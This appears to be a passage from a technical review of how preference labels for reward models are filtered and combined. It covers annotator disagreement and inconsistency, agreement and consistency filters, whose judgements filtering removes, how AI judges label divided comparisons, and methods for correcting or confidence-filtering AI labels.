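The HelpSteer2 sample had no safety disputes. MultiPref probably differs because it includes prompts from Anthropic's harmlessness data. The same filter can therefore remove a lot of safety data from one dataset and almost none from another.

### Labels with no preference behind them

Ghafouri and colleagues question whether annotators' labels express preferences in the first place. They draw on three ideas from research on surveys and decision-making.

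A *non-attitude* is an answer from someone who has no opinion. In 1964 the political scientist Philip Converse reported that people who answered the same political questions months apart often gave answers that looked random. People without an opinion may answer to be cooperative or to avoid seeming ignorant. Adding an "I don't know" option to a survey can change the results greatly.

A *constructed preference* is a judgement that someone forms on the spot from whatever stands out. People choose differently when they read about a "90% survival rate" than when they read about a "10% mortality rate", although the two mean the same thing. They may also choose A over B directly and then score B higher on a numerical scale. Someone who constructs a preference does care about something, but the wording or order of the options affects which considerations come to mind.

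The third idea is that annotators may be answering different questions. One takes "helpful" to mean informative, another emotionally supportive, and a third practical, so they could disagree about a response even if they had identical values. Ghafouri and colleagues would fix this by improving the question, for example by asking about accuracy and completeness separately.

These distinctions matter both for filtering and for training a reward model to predict how divided people are. If ratings are widely spread because annotators had no opinion, a distributional reward model learns to predict a division that doesn't exist.

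### How Ghafouri and colleagues measured inconsistency

The most direct evidence comes from the accidental repeats in PRISM. Ghafouri and colleagues found 44 repeats in which the prompt, response and model were identical but the ratings were at least 15 points apart. They classified 25 as non-attitudes, 14 as constructed preferences, four as confusion or inattention, and one as a real but unsettled opinion.

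One annotator's ratings of 10, 50 and 100 for the same greeting show a non-attitude, meaning the annotator had no real preference. Another annotator gave 87 and then 54 to a neutral answer about whether Kanye is a good role model. The paper classes this as a constructed preference, since the answer could seem either balanced or evasive. A response that only repeated the user's words got 91 one time and 50 another, which suggests the annotator hadn't read it properly.

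The large share of non-attitudes partly reflects how the researchers applied the label. They used it where they couldn't imagine a reasonable preference about the content, so all 18 generic exchanges, such as greetings, received it almost by definition. They also looked only at inconsistent ratings, so the share can't show how common non-attitudes are overall. Still, if someone rates the same greeting both 10 and 100, at least one of those ratings is useless for training.

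They also report that the typical PRISM annotator was inconsistent on 56% of similar pairs. That figure seems to come from a much larger set of pairs matched only on the prompt, so the responses could differ and might deserve different scores.

Ghafouri and colleagues took their second dataset from *PluriHarms* (Li, Mire and colleagues, 2026), in which 100 people rated the harmfulness of 150 prompts from 0 to 100. Nobody rated the same prompt twice, so they looked for pairs of prompts that asked for the same thing in different words, and found three. In 17% of cases, an annotator's two ratings were more than 30 points apart. One person gave 100 to a request for steps to override a nuclear reactor's boron controls while ignoring alarms, but 0 to a request for a plan to maximise the reactor's power by manipulating boron levels while suppressing automatic shutdown.

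Those two requests may not have seemed equivalent to everyone. Annotators rated the second 15 points lower on average, perhaps because maximising power sounds like a normal aim for a reactor. A pair about finding security flaws in an app is stronger evidence, because the two versions had almost the same average rating (48 and 49) but 22% of annotators rated them more than 30 points apart.

To test the effect of filtering, Ghafouri and colleagues used a different measure. AI models sorted the prompts into themes such as child harm or privacy. For each annotator and each theme with at least five prompts, the researchers calculated

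$$\text{inconsistency ratio} = \frac{\text{variance of the annotator's ratings within the theme}}{\text{average variance of equally many of the annotator's ratings, drawn at random}}$$

A ratio near 1 means the annotator's ratings on one theme are as spread out as their ratings on unrelated prompts. According to the paper's main text, removing the most inconsistent annotators flipped the majority harm judgement on 18.6% of prompts and shifted mean ratings by about 13 points.

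The effects look smaller in the appendix. The researchers split the annotators at the median ratio and repeatedly drew five people to vote on each prompt. Compared with drawing from everyone, drawing from the more consistent half flipped the majority on 17 of the 150 prompts, or 11%. Drawing from the less consistent half flipped it on 11 prompts. The 18.6% appears to be the sum of the two, 28 out of 150. The 13 points are the difference between the two halves' average ratings, so removing the less consistent half would raise the overall average by only six or seven points.

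The ratio is also a questionable measure of inconsistency. Li and colleagues designed their prompts to range from benign to clearly harmful. Suppose an annotator rates five prompts about child safety 10, 30, 50, 70 and 90, in line with their severity. If the annotator's other ratings are just as spread out, the ratio is about 1, which Ghafouri and colleagues interpret as a sign of weak or absent preferences. Another annotator rates all five about 90 because they involve children, and gets a ratio near zero. The second annotator counts as more consistent, though the first may have read the prompts more carefully.

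This could also explain why the "consistent" annotators gave higher ratings. People who react mainly to the theme would give high scores to mild prompts on alarming topics. The repeated ratings in PRISM are therefore better evidence of unstable judgement than the ratio is. Ghafouri and colleagues leave open whether filtering on their measures would improve a reward model.

### Filtering annotators instead of comparisons

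An agreement filter removes comparisons on which different people made different choices, while a consistency filter removes annotators who choose differently when they see the same comparison twice. *From Ground Truth to Measurement* (2026) divides variation in labels into four parts, which come from the item, the annotator, that annotator's particular reaction to that item, and momentary noise. The last two look the same if each person judges an item only once, so repeated judgments supply information that votes from different people can't.

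The two filters treat the same annotator quite differently.

| What the annotator does | Filtering comparisons by agreement | Filtering annotators by consistency |
|---|---|---|
| Clicks the wrong button once | Usually drops that comparison | Keeps the annotator and the wrong label |
| Always prefers short answers when others prefer long ones | Drops the comparisons | Keeps the annotator |
| Has no preferences and picks at random | Drops many comparisons, but keeps some by chance | Probably removes the annotator |
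| Misreads the instructions in the same way every time | Drops the comparisons unless others misread them too | Keeps the annotator |

Checking consistency by showing annotators some items twice is cheap. In Ghafouri and colleagues' example, a developer buys 10,000 labels for $5,000, and repeating 5% of the items adds $250. Getting three labels on every comparison would triple the cost. They recommend at least 15 to 20 repeats per annotator, which is only enough to catch extreme cases. With 20 repeats, an annotator who repeats 80% of their choices in the long run could score anywhere from 60% to 95%, and someone clicking at random would score at least 60% about a quarter of the time.

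A strict threshold would also remove thoughtful annotators. An annotator who weighs accuracy against brevity and picks A over B three times out of four would make the same choice on two showings of the pair only 62.5% of the time. Ghafouri and colleagues accept that this can be a real but weak preference and that training on it can be reasonable. In the earlier memory experiment, people seemed to repeat slight preferences less often than strong ones, so annotators who are given closer comparisons will look less reliable. A fair check would give everyone repeated comparisons of similar difficulty.

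An annotator who gives the same label every time may still have misunderstood the question. In *Understanding Annotator Safety Policy with Interpretability*, Oesterling, Ren and colleagues (2026) studied DICES, a set of 350 chatbot conversations that 123 people each rated for safety. They fitted simple rules to each person's labels and compared them with rules fitted to experts' labels. Some annotators had marked a conversation unsafe because of what the user said, although the task was to judge only the chatbot's response.

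Other annotators marked a response unsafe if the chatbot changed the subject instead of refusing. The experts considered this safe, but the instructions were unclear on this point. Oesterling and colleagues recommend better training for the first problem and clearer instructions for the second. An agreement filter would drop the affected comparisons without fixing either problem for the next batch.

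Developers more often remove annotators who disagree with everyone else, as the vendor for HelpSteer2 did. *Balancing Quality and Variation* (Fleisig, Orlikowski and colleagues, 2025) tested this on two datasets in which earlier quality checks had flagged some annotators as spammers. They were 19 of the 123 annotators in DICES and 40 of the 207 in a survey of Amazon Mechanical Turk workers. The researchers ranked annotators by their average kappa with the others, and by two other statistical methods, and removed those at the bottom.

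On DICES, kappa and one of the other methods identified spammers slightly better than assuming there were none, and worked best when they removed only 2–4% of annotators. On the survey, no method did better than removing nobody. Once they had removed about 5% of annotators, all the methods eventually moved the average labels away from those of the genuine annotators, often because they were removing people who sincerely disagreed.

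Most spammers gave answers similar to everyone else's. The ones who stood out tended to give the same answer repeatedly, so a consistency filter could miss them too. An annotator who always clicks the response on the left will look perfectly consistent unless the developer swaps the order of the responses when repeating a question. Fleisig and colleagues suggest also using evidence such as time spent on the task and test questions with known answers.

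A developer can also filter labels by the cause of disagreement. *Learning Ordinal Probabilistic Reward from Preferences* (2026) removes logically inconsistent labels but keeps differences of opinion about quality. In its example, however, two annotators agree on which response is better and differ only over whether the other is normal or bad. It doesn't cover annotators who prefer opposite responses, which is the case that matters for an agreement filter.

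### Whose judgements a filter removes

Filtering for agreement removes minority opinions, and it affects some groups more than others if their members dissent more often. How uneven the effect is seems to depend on the task, and the evidence comes mostly from safety and toxicity ratings.

Oesterling and colleagues compared the majority view within each demographic group in DICES with the overall majority view. Most groups considered some conversations unsafe that the overall vote marked safe. Women, white people, Gen Z and people with a college degree, the largest groups in their categories, had the rules closest to the overall vote. Groups also disagreed with one another, as in a conversation where a user argues that the Earth is flat and the chatbot talks kindly about the wonders of nature before asking about Mount Everest. Millennials tended to call this unsafe, while older annotators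 were more likely to accept it. The rules could only count towards "unsafe", so this method would miss any group that gets outvoted when it considers a response safe.

Demographics are a poor guide to how an individual will rate an item. *Modeling Annotator Disagreement with Demographic-Aware Experts and Synthetic Perspectives* (2025) found that they predicted DICES ratings only weakly, but predicted another dataset's toxicity ratings strongly. In *PluriHarms*, annotators' traits explained 2.3% of the variation in harm ratings, or 6.9% when the model included combinations of traits, while features of the prompts explained 27%. People with more experience of online toxicity gave higher harm ratings, while men and more educated or liberal annotators gave lower ones.

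*Are we chasing ghosts?* (2026) finds that some polarisation among annotators can't be attributed to any group, known or unknown. On safety questions, filtering for agreement therefore probably removes mainly individual dissenters, with a smaller bias against particular groups.

Smaller groups' opinions also take more labels per item to recover, as *NUTMEG* (2025) found in simulations where groups made up between 10% and 50% of the annotators. If a group makes up a tenth of the pool and each comparison has three annotators, 73% of comparisons would have nobody from that group. In the rest, one dissenting vote from the group would be enough for a unanimity filter to discard the comparison.

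*The Consensus Trap* (2026), a review, argues that high agreement scores require removing people or labels that differ, and that the result typically defaults to a Western, white, male perspective. The first claim fits HelpSteer2, where kappa rose sharply as labels were dropped. Whether the second holds depends on who the annotators are, because filtering for agreement favours the most common opinion among the people the developer hired. In DICES, for example, women were the larger group.

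Comparing annotators' demographics before and after filtering can miss a shift in opinion. Ghafouri and colleagues found that traits such as age, education and politics barely predicted an annotator's inconsistency ratio, but that annotators with higher ratios tended to be more lenient, giving lower harm ratings on average (a correlation of −0.65). Removing them would leave the demographic mix much the same and make the remaining judgements stricter.

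Checking the mix of topics can miss such a shift too. *Examining Social Attribution in LLM Reasoning* (2026) removed 1,161 of 8,800 questions because two experts had assigned responsibility or blame differently. The proportions of question types stayed similar, but the frequencies of the judgements changed. A developer therefore needs to compare the labels themselves, for example by checking how often the chosen response is the longer one or a refusal.

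The way disagreeing ratings are combined can affect the final model. *Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment Reveals Trade-offs* (2025) trained models on ratings combined in five different ways. Keeping every rating reduced toxicity about 53% more than majority voting did, and nearly six times as much as keeping only items with full consensus. Averaging the ratings worked about as well as keeping them all. Requiring full consensus also leaves fewer items to train on, which could explain much of its poor result.

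## How AI labels behave where humans disagree, and whether the two can be combined

A dataset labelled by a single AI model contains no record of human disagreement. Ties or probabilities near 50% could partly stand in for that record, but the evidence suggests that AI labellers usually don't give them when people are divided.

### AI judges on divided comparisons

Zhang and colleagues gave an AI judge comparisons from MultiPref and HelpSteer2. They used a judging prompt that allows ties, taken from the chatbot benchmark Arena-Hard. The table shows how often the judge picked a winner.

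| What the human annotators did | MultiPref | HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|
| Agreed on a winner | 73.1% | 64.6% |
| Mostly called it a tie | 42.6% | 51.9% |
| Disagreed about the winner | 73.8% | 57.3% |
| Strongly preferred opposite responses | 76.0% | 65.0% |

On MultiPref, the judge picked a winner just as often when people disagreed as when they agreed. It called more ties on comparisons that people also called ties, so it can detect when two responses are similar in quality. On HelpSteer2, it picked a winner less often when people disagreed in general, but not when they strongly preferred opposite responses.

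The size of a model's preference is no better at identifying disagreement. Two large public reward models also failed Zhang and colleagues' test of whether a small gap between two responses' scores indicates that people disagree about them. The 27-billion-parameter model had an AUROC of 0.494, about the same as guessing. The 70-billion-parameter model had an AUROC of 0.400, which means that it tended to score the two responses further apart when people disagreed than when they agreed.

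Zhang and colleagues also examined the judge's choices on MultiPref comparisons that had divided annotators and whose prompts came from Anthropic's harmlessness data. When one response complied and the other refused, the judge chose the one that complied 68% of the time and the refusal 18% of the time. When both refused, a response that suggested professional help won 77% of the time against one that didn't, while a response that simply stated it couldn't comply lost 71% of the time. On ambiguous requests from another dataset, the judge gave an average of 8.48 out of 10 to responses that answered several possible readings and 6.94 to responses that asked the user what they meant.

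These figures don't show that the judge was wrong. If most annotators preferred the response that complied, a judge that always chose the majority's preference would produce equally lopsided figures, and Zhang and colleagues don't report how the human votes split. But training on the judge's choices hides the disagreement among annotators whether or not the judge matched the majority. Excluding ties, the judge preferred the complying response 79% of the time, and a reward model that learned only this pattern would score complying about 1.3 points higher than refusing. A developer who wants the language model to refuse or ask for clarification in such cases would be training it to do the opposite, unless the labeller's instructions addressed them.

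### Consistency and correctness

Asking the same labeller again doesn't solve this, because repetition removes random variation but not the labeller's bias towards long answers. Suppose 60% of people prefer the short necklace answer, but an AI labeller picks the long one 95% of the time. If a developer asks it 32 times and takes the majority, as Banerjee and colleagues did for their synthetic data, the long answer will almost always win.

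Using several models as judges helps only if they make different mistakes. If three judges are each right 80% of the time and err independently, any two of them agree on 68% of comparisons, and their majority vote is right about 90% of the time. If they all make the same mistakes, they agree on every comparison, but the vote is right only 80% of the time. High agreement among AI judges can therefore mean that they share the same biases.

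*Building Legal Reward Models for Grounding and Abstention* (Franzone, Noël and colleagues, 2026) measured how much the choice of AI judge affects preference labels. The researchers had four language models use retrieved passages to answer 100 expert-written questions about criminal law in Victoria, Australia. In half of the conditions, they had removed the passage with the answer. An AI judge then labelled all 2,400 responses for whether they attempted an answer and, if so, whether the passages supported it and whether it was correct and complete. A fixed rule turned these labels into 1,220 preference pairs. For example, when the passage with the answer was missing, declining to answer ranked above answering.

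Three other AI models then labelled the same responses. Applying the rule to their labels left the preferred response unchanged in 91.7% of the pairs and reversed the preference in 1.2%. The remaining 7% presumably became ties.

Most of those pairs were easy, however. In 957 of them, one response attempted an answer and the other didn't, and 99.8% of these kept their direction. The other 263 pairs depended on whether an answer was supported, correct or complete, which is where a developer would most want a reliable judge. The published figures imply that only about 62% of these kept their direction.

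No lawyer checked the labels. The AI judges had an expert's reference answer when they assessed correctness and completeness, so they weren't relying only on their own knowledge of the law. Still, Franzone and colleagues acknowledge that agreement among AI judges doesn't replace validation by legal experts. The 91.7% figure shows that the result depends little on which AI model does the judging, but it could be just as high if all four models misunderstood the same legal point.

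This agreement also didn't make the pairs good training data. Responses that declined to answer averaged about 11 tokens (word fragments), while the answers paired with them averaged about 100, so length could easily interfere with what a model learned. Training on the original pairs raised an 8-billion-parameter model's accuracy only from 59.3% to 61.9%. After the researchers rewrote responses to make the lengths more similar, accuracy reached 81.8%. They apparently rewrote the test pairs in the same way, which probably explains some of the gain.

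### Correcting AI labels with human ones

If people label some of the same comparisons as the AI labeller, a developer can estimate the labeller's bias and subtract it. *A Statistical Framework for Alignment with Biased AI Feedback* does this within direct preference optimisation. It uses a large set of N comparisons with AI labels and a smaller set of n comparisons with both human and AI labels. If ℓ is the usual loss for one label, the corrected loss is

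$$L = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{\text{AI set}} \ell(\text{AI label}) \;-\; \frac{1}{n}\sum_{\text{human set}} w_i\,\big[\ell(\text{AI label}) - \ell(\text{human label})\big]$$

The first term is the ordinary training loss on AI labels. The second uses the comparisons where the human choice is known to estimate how far the AI labels distort that loss. If the human and AI labels on a comparison match, the correction in brackets is zero.

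Suppose every comparison resembles the necklace pair, with the AI labeller picking the long answer 95% of the time and people picking it 75% of the time. Training on AI labels alone would push the predicted probability towards 0.95, which corresponds to a gap Δ of 2.94. The slope of the first term is σ(Δ) − 0.95, and the correction adds 0.20. The total slope is σ(Δ) − 0.75, so the loss is lowest when the predicted probability equals the human rate of 0.75, at a gap of 1.10.

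The weight w_i allows the two sets to contain responses from different models. It is the probability that the model behind the AI set would write a given pair of responses, divided by the probability that the model behind the human set would. The weight doesn't adjust for differences in the prompts, so human labels on cooking questions can't be relied on to correct AI labels on legal questions.

The paper's guarantee for this method assumes that

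- human choices follow the Bradley–Terry model, and some language model in the class being trained can represent the true rewards;
- the starting model's probabilities and the weights never get too close to zero;
- the class of possible models isn't too complex, which limits how easily training can memorise labels;
- the AI label differs from the human label at a limited rate, ν.

Under these assumptions, the trained model's expected reward falls short of the best possible by an amount of order

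$$\frac{1}{\tau\epsilon}\left(\sqrt{\frac{v}{N}} + \sqrt{\frac{v\,\nu}{n}} + \sqrt{\nu}\,\lVert \hat{w} - w \rVert\right)$$

where τ is the KL penalty, ε is the lower limit from the second assumption, v measures the complexity of the model class, and the last term reflects errors in estimating the weights. With human labels alone, the middle term would be √(v/n). If the AI labeller differs from people on a quarter of comparisons, 1,000 human labels therefore do roughly the work of 4,000, provided AI labels are plentiful and the weights are accurate. (The result is an upper bound, so the real saving could be different.)

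Human disagreement limits that saving. If people split three to one on every comparison, even a perfect predictor of the majority's choice can't bring ν below 25%.

The experiments compared three ways of training a language model. The table shows win rates against the starting model for film reviews and against reference responses for the other tasks, where the models generated output at low randomness.

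| Task | Mixed labels, uncorrected | Mixed labels, corrected | All labels from the trusted source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Positive film reviews | 83.9% | 93.3% | 96.1% |
| Summaries | 65.0% | 78.8% | 80.4% |
| Dialogue | 55.3% | 67.1% | 68.0% |
| Dialogue, with a real AI labeller | 72.3% | 79.1% | 83.7% |

In the first three rows, the researchers simulated the AI labels by flipping 40% of the trusted labels at random, then revealed the original labels for 20% of the comparisons. The corrected method recovered most of the lost performance, but random flips are a poor imitation of an AI labeller that consistently favours long answers or compliance. Chowdhury and colleagues' corrected loss can handle random flips without extra human labels if the flip rate is known.

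The experiments also lack a model trained only on the 20% of comparisons with trusted labels. Of every 100 labels, 20 are trusted, and by the earlier rule of thumb the other 80, with 40% errors, add about as much as three more clean labels. Discarding the simulated AI labels might therefore have worked nearly as well.

The last row is more realistic because the AI labels came from a small language model, Qwen3-1.7B. But a larger Qwen model stood in for the human annotators and also judged the results. The two models agreed on 62% of comparisons. In a summarisation test of a related method that doesn't assume the Bradley–Terry model, the larger Qwen model supplied the biased labels and OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b stood in for the human annotators. These two models agreed on 78% of comparisons, and the correction raised the win rate only from 77.6% to 79.0%. The tests show that the correction can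 move a model towards whichever labels the developer treats as true, but not how well it works with real people and a strong AI labeller.

### Keeping the labels a model is surest of

Another way to combine the two sources is to train a small AI labeller on some human labels and use only its most confident labels on the rest. Afzali, Jeon and Brbić (2026), in *When Weak LLMs Speak with Confidence, Preference Alignment Gets Stronger*, trained a 125-million-parameter OPT model as a reward model on 30% of the comparisons in HH-RLHF. It labelled the other 70%, and they measured its confidence in each label by the difference between its scores for the two responses. They then used direct preference optimisation to train a 1.3-billion-parameter OPT model on different shares of those labels. They repeated this with Qwen models of 0.5 and 7 billion parameters.

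| Labels used on the remaining 70% | OPT | Qwen |
|---|---|---|
| AI labels, most confident 30% | 70.0% | 66.9% |
| AI labels, most confident 50% | 67.8% | 64.0% |
| AI labels, most confident 75% | 67.3% | 61.0% |
| All AI labels | 66.7% | 60.8% |
| All human labels | 65.7% | 60.4% |

Each figure is the share of prompts on which a separate reward model scored the trained model's response above the starting model's, averaged across the results for harmlessness, helpfulness and the two combined.

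A plausible reason for the improvement is that the small model would probably rank the study advice above "That's a tough one", whichever the annotator chose, whereas Lin and colleagues' confidence filter kept the original label. Low confidence can also identify comparisons a model can't learn from, such as one of Afzali and colleagues' examples, where both responses to a question about George Bush and Iraq are "You're welcome."

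The evidence that the filtered labels beat human labels is weak, however. The scores for OPT and Qwen come from single training runs, and they were assigned by a reward model from *Skywork-Reward-V2* (Liu, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) rather than by people. On the combined data, the OPT model trained on human labels scored 64.4% in this experiment but 71.5% elsewhere in the paper, in what appears to be the same setup. The filtered model's 67.7% falls between the two, so whether it did better depends on which figure is used. Afzali and colleagues also didn't test human labels on the same confident 30% of comparisons, which would have shown whether the benefit came from the labels or from the choice of comparisons.

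They prefer to weight the AI labels by confidence instead of dropping any. The weight is 2σ(Δ) − 1, where Δ is the small model's score gap, so a gap of 0.8 gives a weight of 0.38 and a gap of 3 gives 0.91. Across the OPT and Qwen tests, weighting averaged 72.3%, against 68.5% for keeping the top 30%. With GPT-4 as the judge and larger language models, weighting also beat human labels on average, by 56.3% to 53.1% for OPT and 83.1% to 77.8% for Qwen. The GPT-4 comparison is better evidence because it doesn't depend on a reward model's scores.

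Neither method can replace an agreement filter. Zhang and colleagues' results on MultiPref suggest that a confidence filter would keep many comparisons on which people disagree, each with a single label. The small model's confidence also depends on its training data. When harmlessness comparisons made up 80% of that data instead of half, the larger model's helpfulness score fell from 63.6% to 60.5%.

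Confidence weighting also worked badly on new kinds of responses. In one test, the small model labelled responses that a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model wrote during training. The trained model scored 55.1% on HH-RLHF, compared with 85.3% when a ready-made reward model supplied the labels. Afzali and colleagues attribute the gap to the new responses being different from those the small model had trained on.

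### How Skywork-Reward-V2 combines people and models

Liu and colleagues at the Chinese company Skywork AI used human labels throughout their process, to find the reward model's mistakes and guide AI labellers. They collected 40 million existing comparisons from public datasets, over 99% of which contain AI-written prompts or responses. In the first stage, they did the following:

1. Fewer than 20 trained annotators verified labels on a sample of comparisons. They had to check facts with a search engine and have a language model run any code, but they made the final judgement themselves.
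2. The team trained a reward model on AI-labelled comparisons and tested it on the human-verified ones.
3. For each verified comparison, they retrieved similar unverified ones. They took eight if the reward model had chosen the wrong response and fewer if it was confident of the right one. A probability of 0.7 for the right response meant retrieving three.
4. Several language models labelled the new comparisons, with up to eight similar human-verified examples in the prompt. Each model answered repeatedly, and the team combined its answers before combining the results across models.

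The team repeated this cycle eight times and accumulated about a million comparisons. The second stage covered the remaining tens of millions without further human labelling. It used two reward models, the best from the first stage and a "gold" model trained only on human-verified labels. A comparison kept its original label if the gold model agreed with it and either the other reward model or the AI labellers did too. The main training set kept 26 million comparisons. For an experimental version, the team also flipped the labels on discarded comparisons and put them back.

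To test the second stage, Liu and colleagues asked people to judge a random sample of comparisons. People agreed with 86% of the labels that the two reward models kept and 92% of those they flipped. When two older public reward models did the filtering, agreement was 71% and 60%. With the gold model alone, it was 84% and 88%. The improvement therefore came mainly from training on human-verified labels and much less from requiring two models to agree.

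Another experiment compared different uses of the first-stage data. The scores are averages across reward-model benchmarks after eight rounds.

| Training data | Average score |
|---|---|
| All comparisons with their original labels | 72.2 |
| Only comparisons whose labels passed human and AI checks | 79.0 |
| The same, plus rejected comparisons with flipped labels | 83.0 |
| Comparisons filtered by AI labellers and a reward model, without human guidance | 74.2 |
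| The same, plus rejected comparisons with flipped labels | 74.5 |

Filtering with human guidance added 6.8 points despite leaving less data, and flipping the rejected labels added another four. Without human guidance, filtering added two points and flipping added almost nothing. As in the experiments by Wang, Zheng and colleagues, many rejected comparisons were useful once their labels were reversed, so dropping them wasted information.

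This is strong evidence for checking public preference labels, but it doesn't test the effect of dropping comparisons on which people disagree. "Agreement" here means that an existing label, often from an AI model, matches a newer and more careful one. The team also avoided contested comparisons. AI models rated each comparison for objectivity and controversy, and annotators worked first on those that seemed objective and uncontroversial. The team discarded a comparison if an annotator couldn't tell which response was better.

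The resources annotators had also made a large difference. In an early round, human labelling raised the average score by 0.4 points when annotators saw only the conversation and the two responses, and by 3.2 points when they also had guidelines, search engines and AI tools. The team had checked beforehand that the comparisons used in each condition gave results within 0.6 points of each other, so the 0.4-point gain could easily be noise.

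AI labellers had more trouble with subjective comparisons than with objective ones. Liu and colleagues measured how often different methods matched their human-verified labels.

| Who labelled the comparison | Objective | Subjective |
|---|---|---|
| AI models alone | 75% | 63% |
| People without AI tools | 81% | 76% |
| AI models shown similar human-verified examples | 93% | 84% |

AI models alone did worse than unaided people by six points on objective comparisons and 13 on subjective ones. The method in the last row looks better than human labelling, but annotators had used AI tools to produce the verified labels, so the comparison probably favours methods that also use AI. On subjective comparisons, the examples may mainly have taught the models the tastes of a small team of annotators.

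The reward models also produced better language models. After reinforcement learning with the new 8-billion-parameter reward model, Llama 3.1 8B averaged 40.9 on four chat benchmarks, compared with 34.4 using an older Skywork reward model and 33.2 before reinforcement learning. AI judges score these benchmarks. One of them is WildBench, where Zhang and colleagues found that refusals and requests for clarification tended to lose.

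When the team mixed comparisons with opposite preferences in early experiments, reward models tended to learn irrelevant features such as formatting, which counts against training on every label. The team gives no figures and describes the finding as under-studied.

### What counts as the right label

These methods define a correct label differently, and the difference matters most when people disagree. Suppose three people prefer the long necklace answer and one prefers the short one.

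| Method | Standard for a correct label | What enters training |
|---|---|---|
| Unanimity filter | People's consensus | Nothing |
| All-label training | Each person's own choice | Three labels for the long answer, one for the short |
| AI labeller | A model's reading of its instructions | Whichever answer the model thinks fits them |
| AI labels with bias correction | The average human choice | AI labels, with a correction towards 75% for the long answer |
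| Confidence filter on AI labels | A small model's prediction of human choices | Probably the long answer, or nothing if the model is unsure |
| Skywork's process | The judgement of trained annotators with guidelines and tools | One answer, or nothing if an annotator can't decide |

If the labellers are careful, most of these standards should lead to the same label for a question with a checkable answer, but they may lead to different labels for the question about physically disciplining a pet. An AI labeller can follow a rule against describing physical punishment if the developer has written one. Zhang and colleagues' results suggest that without such a rule, it will usually choose the response that complies with the request.
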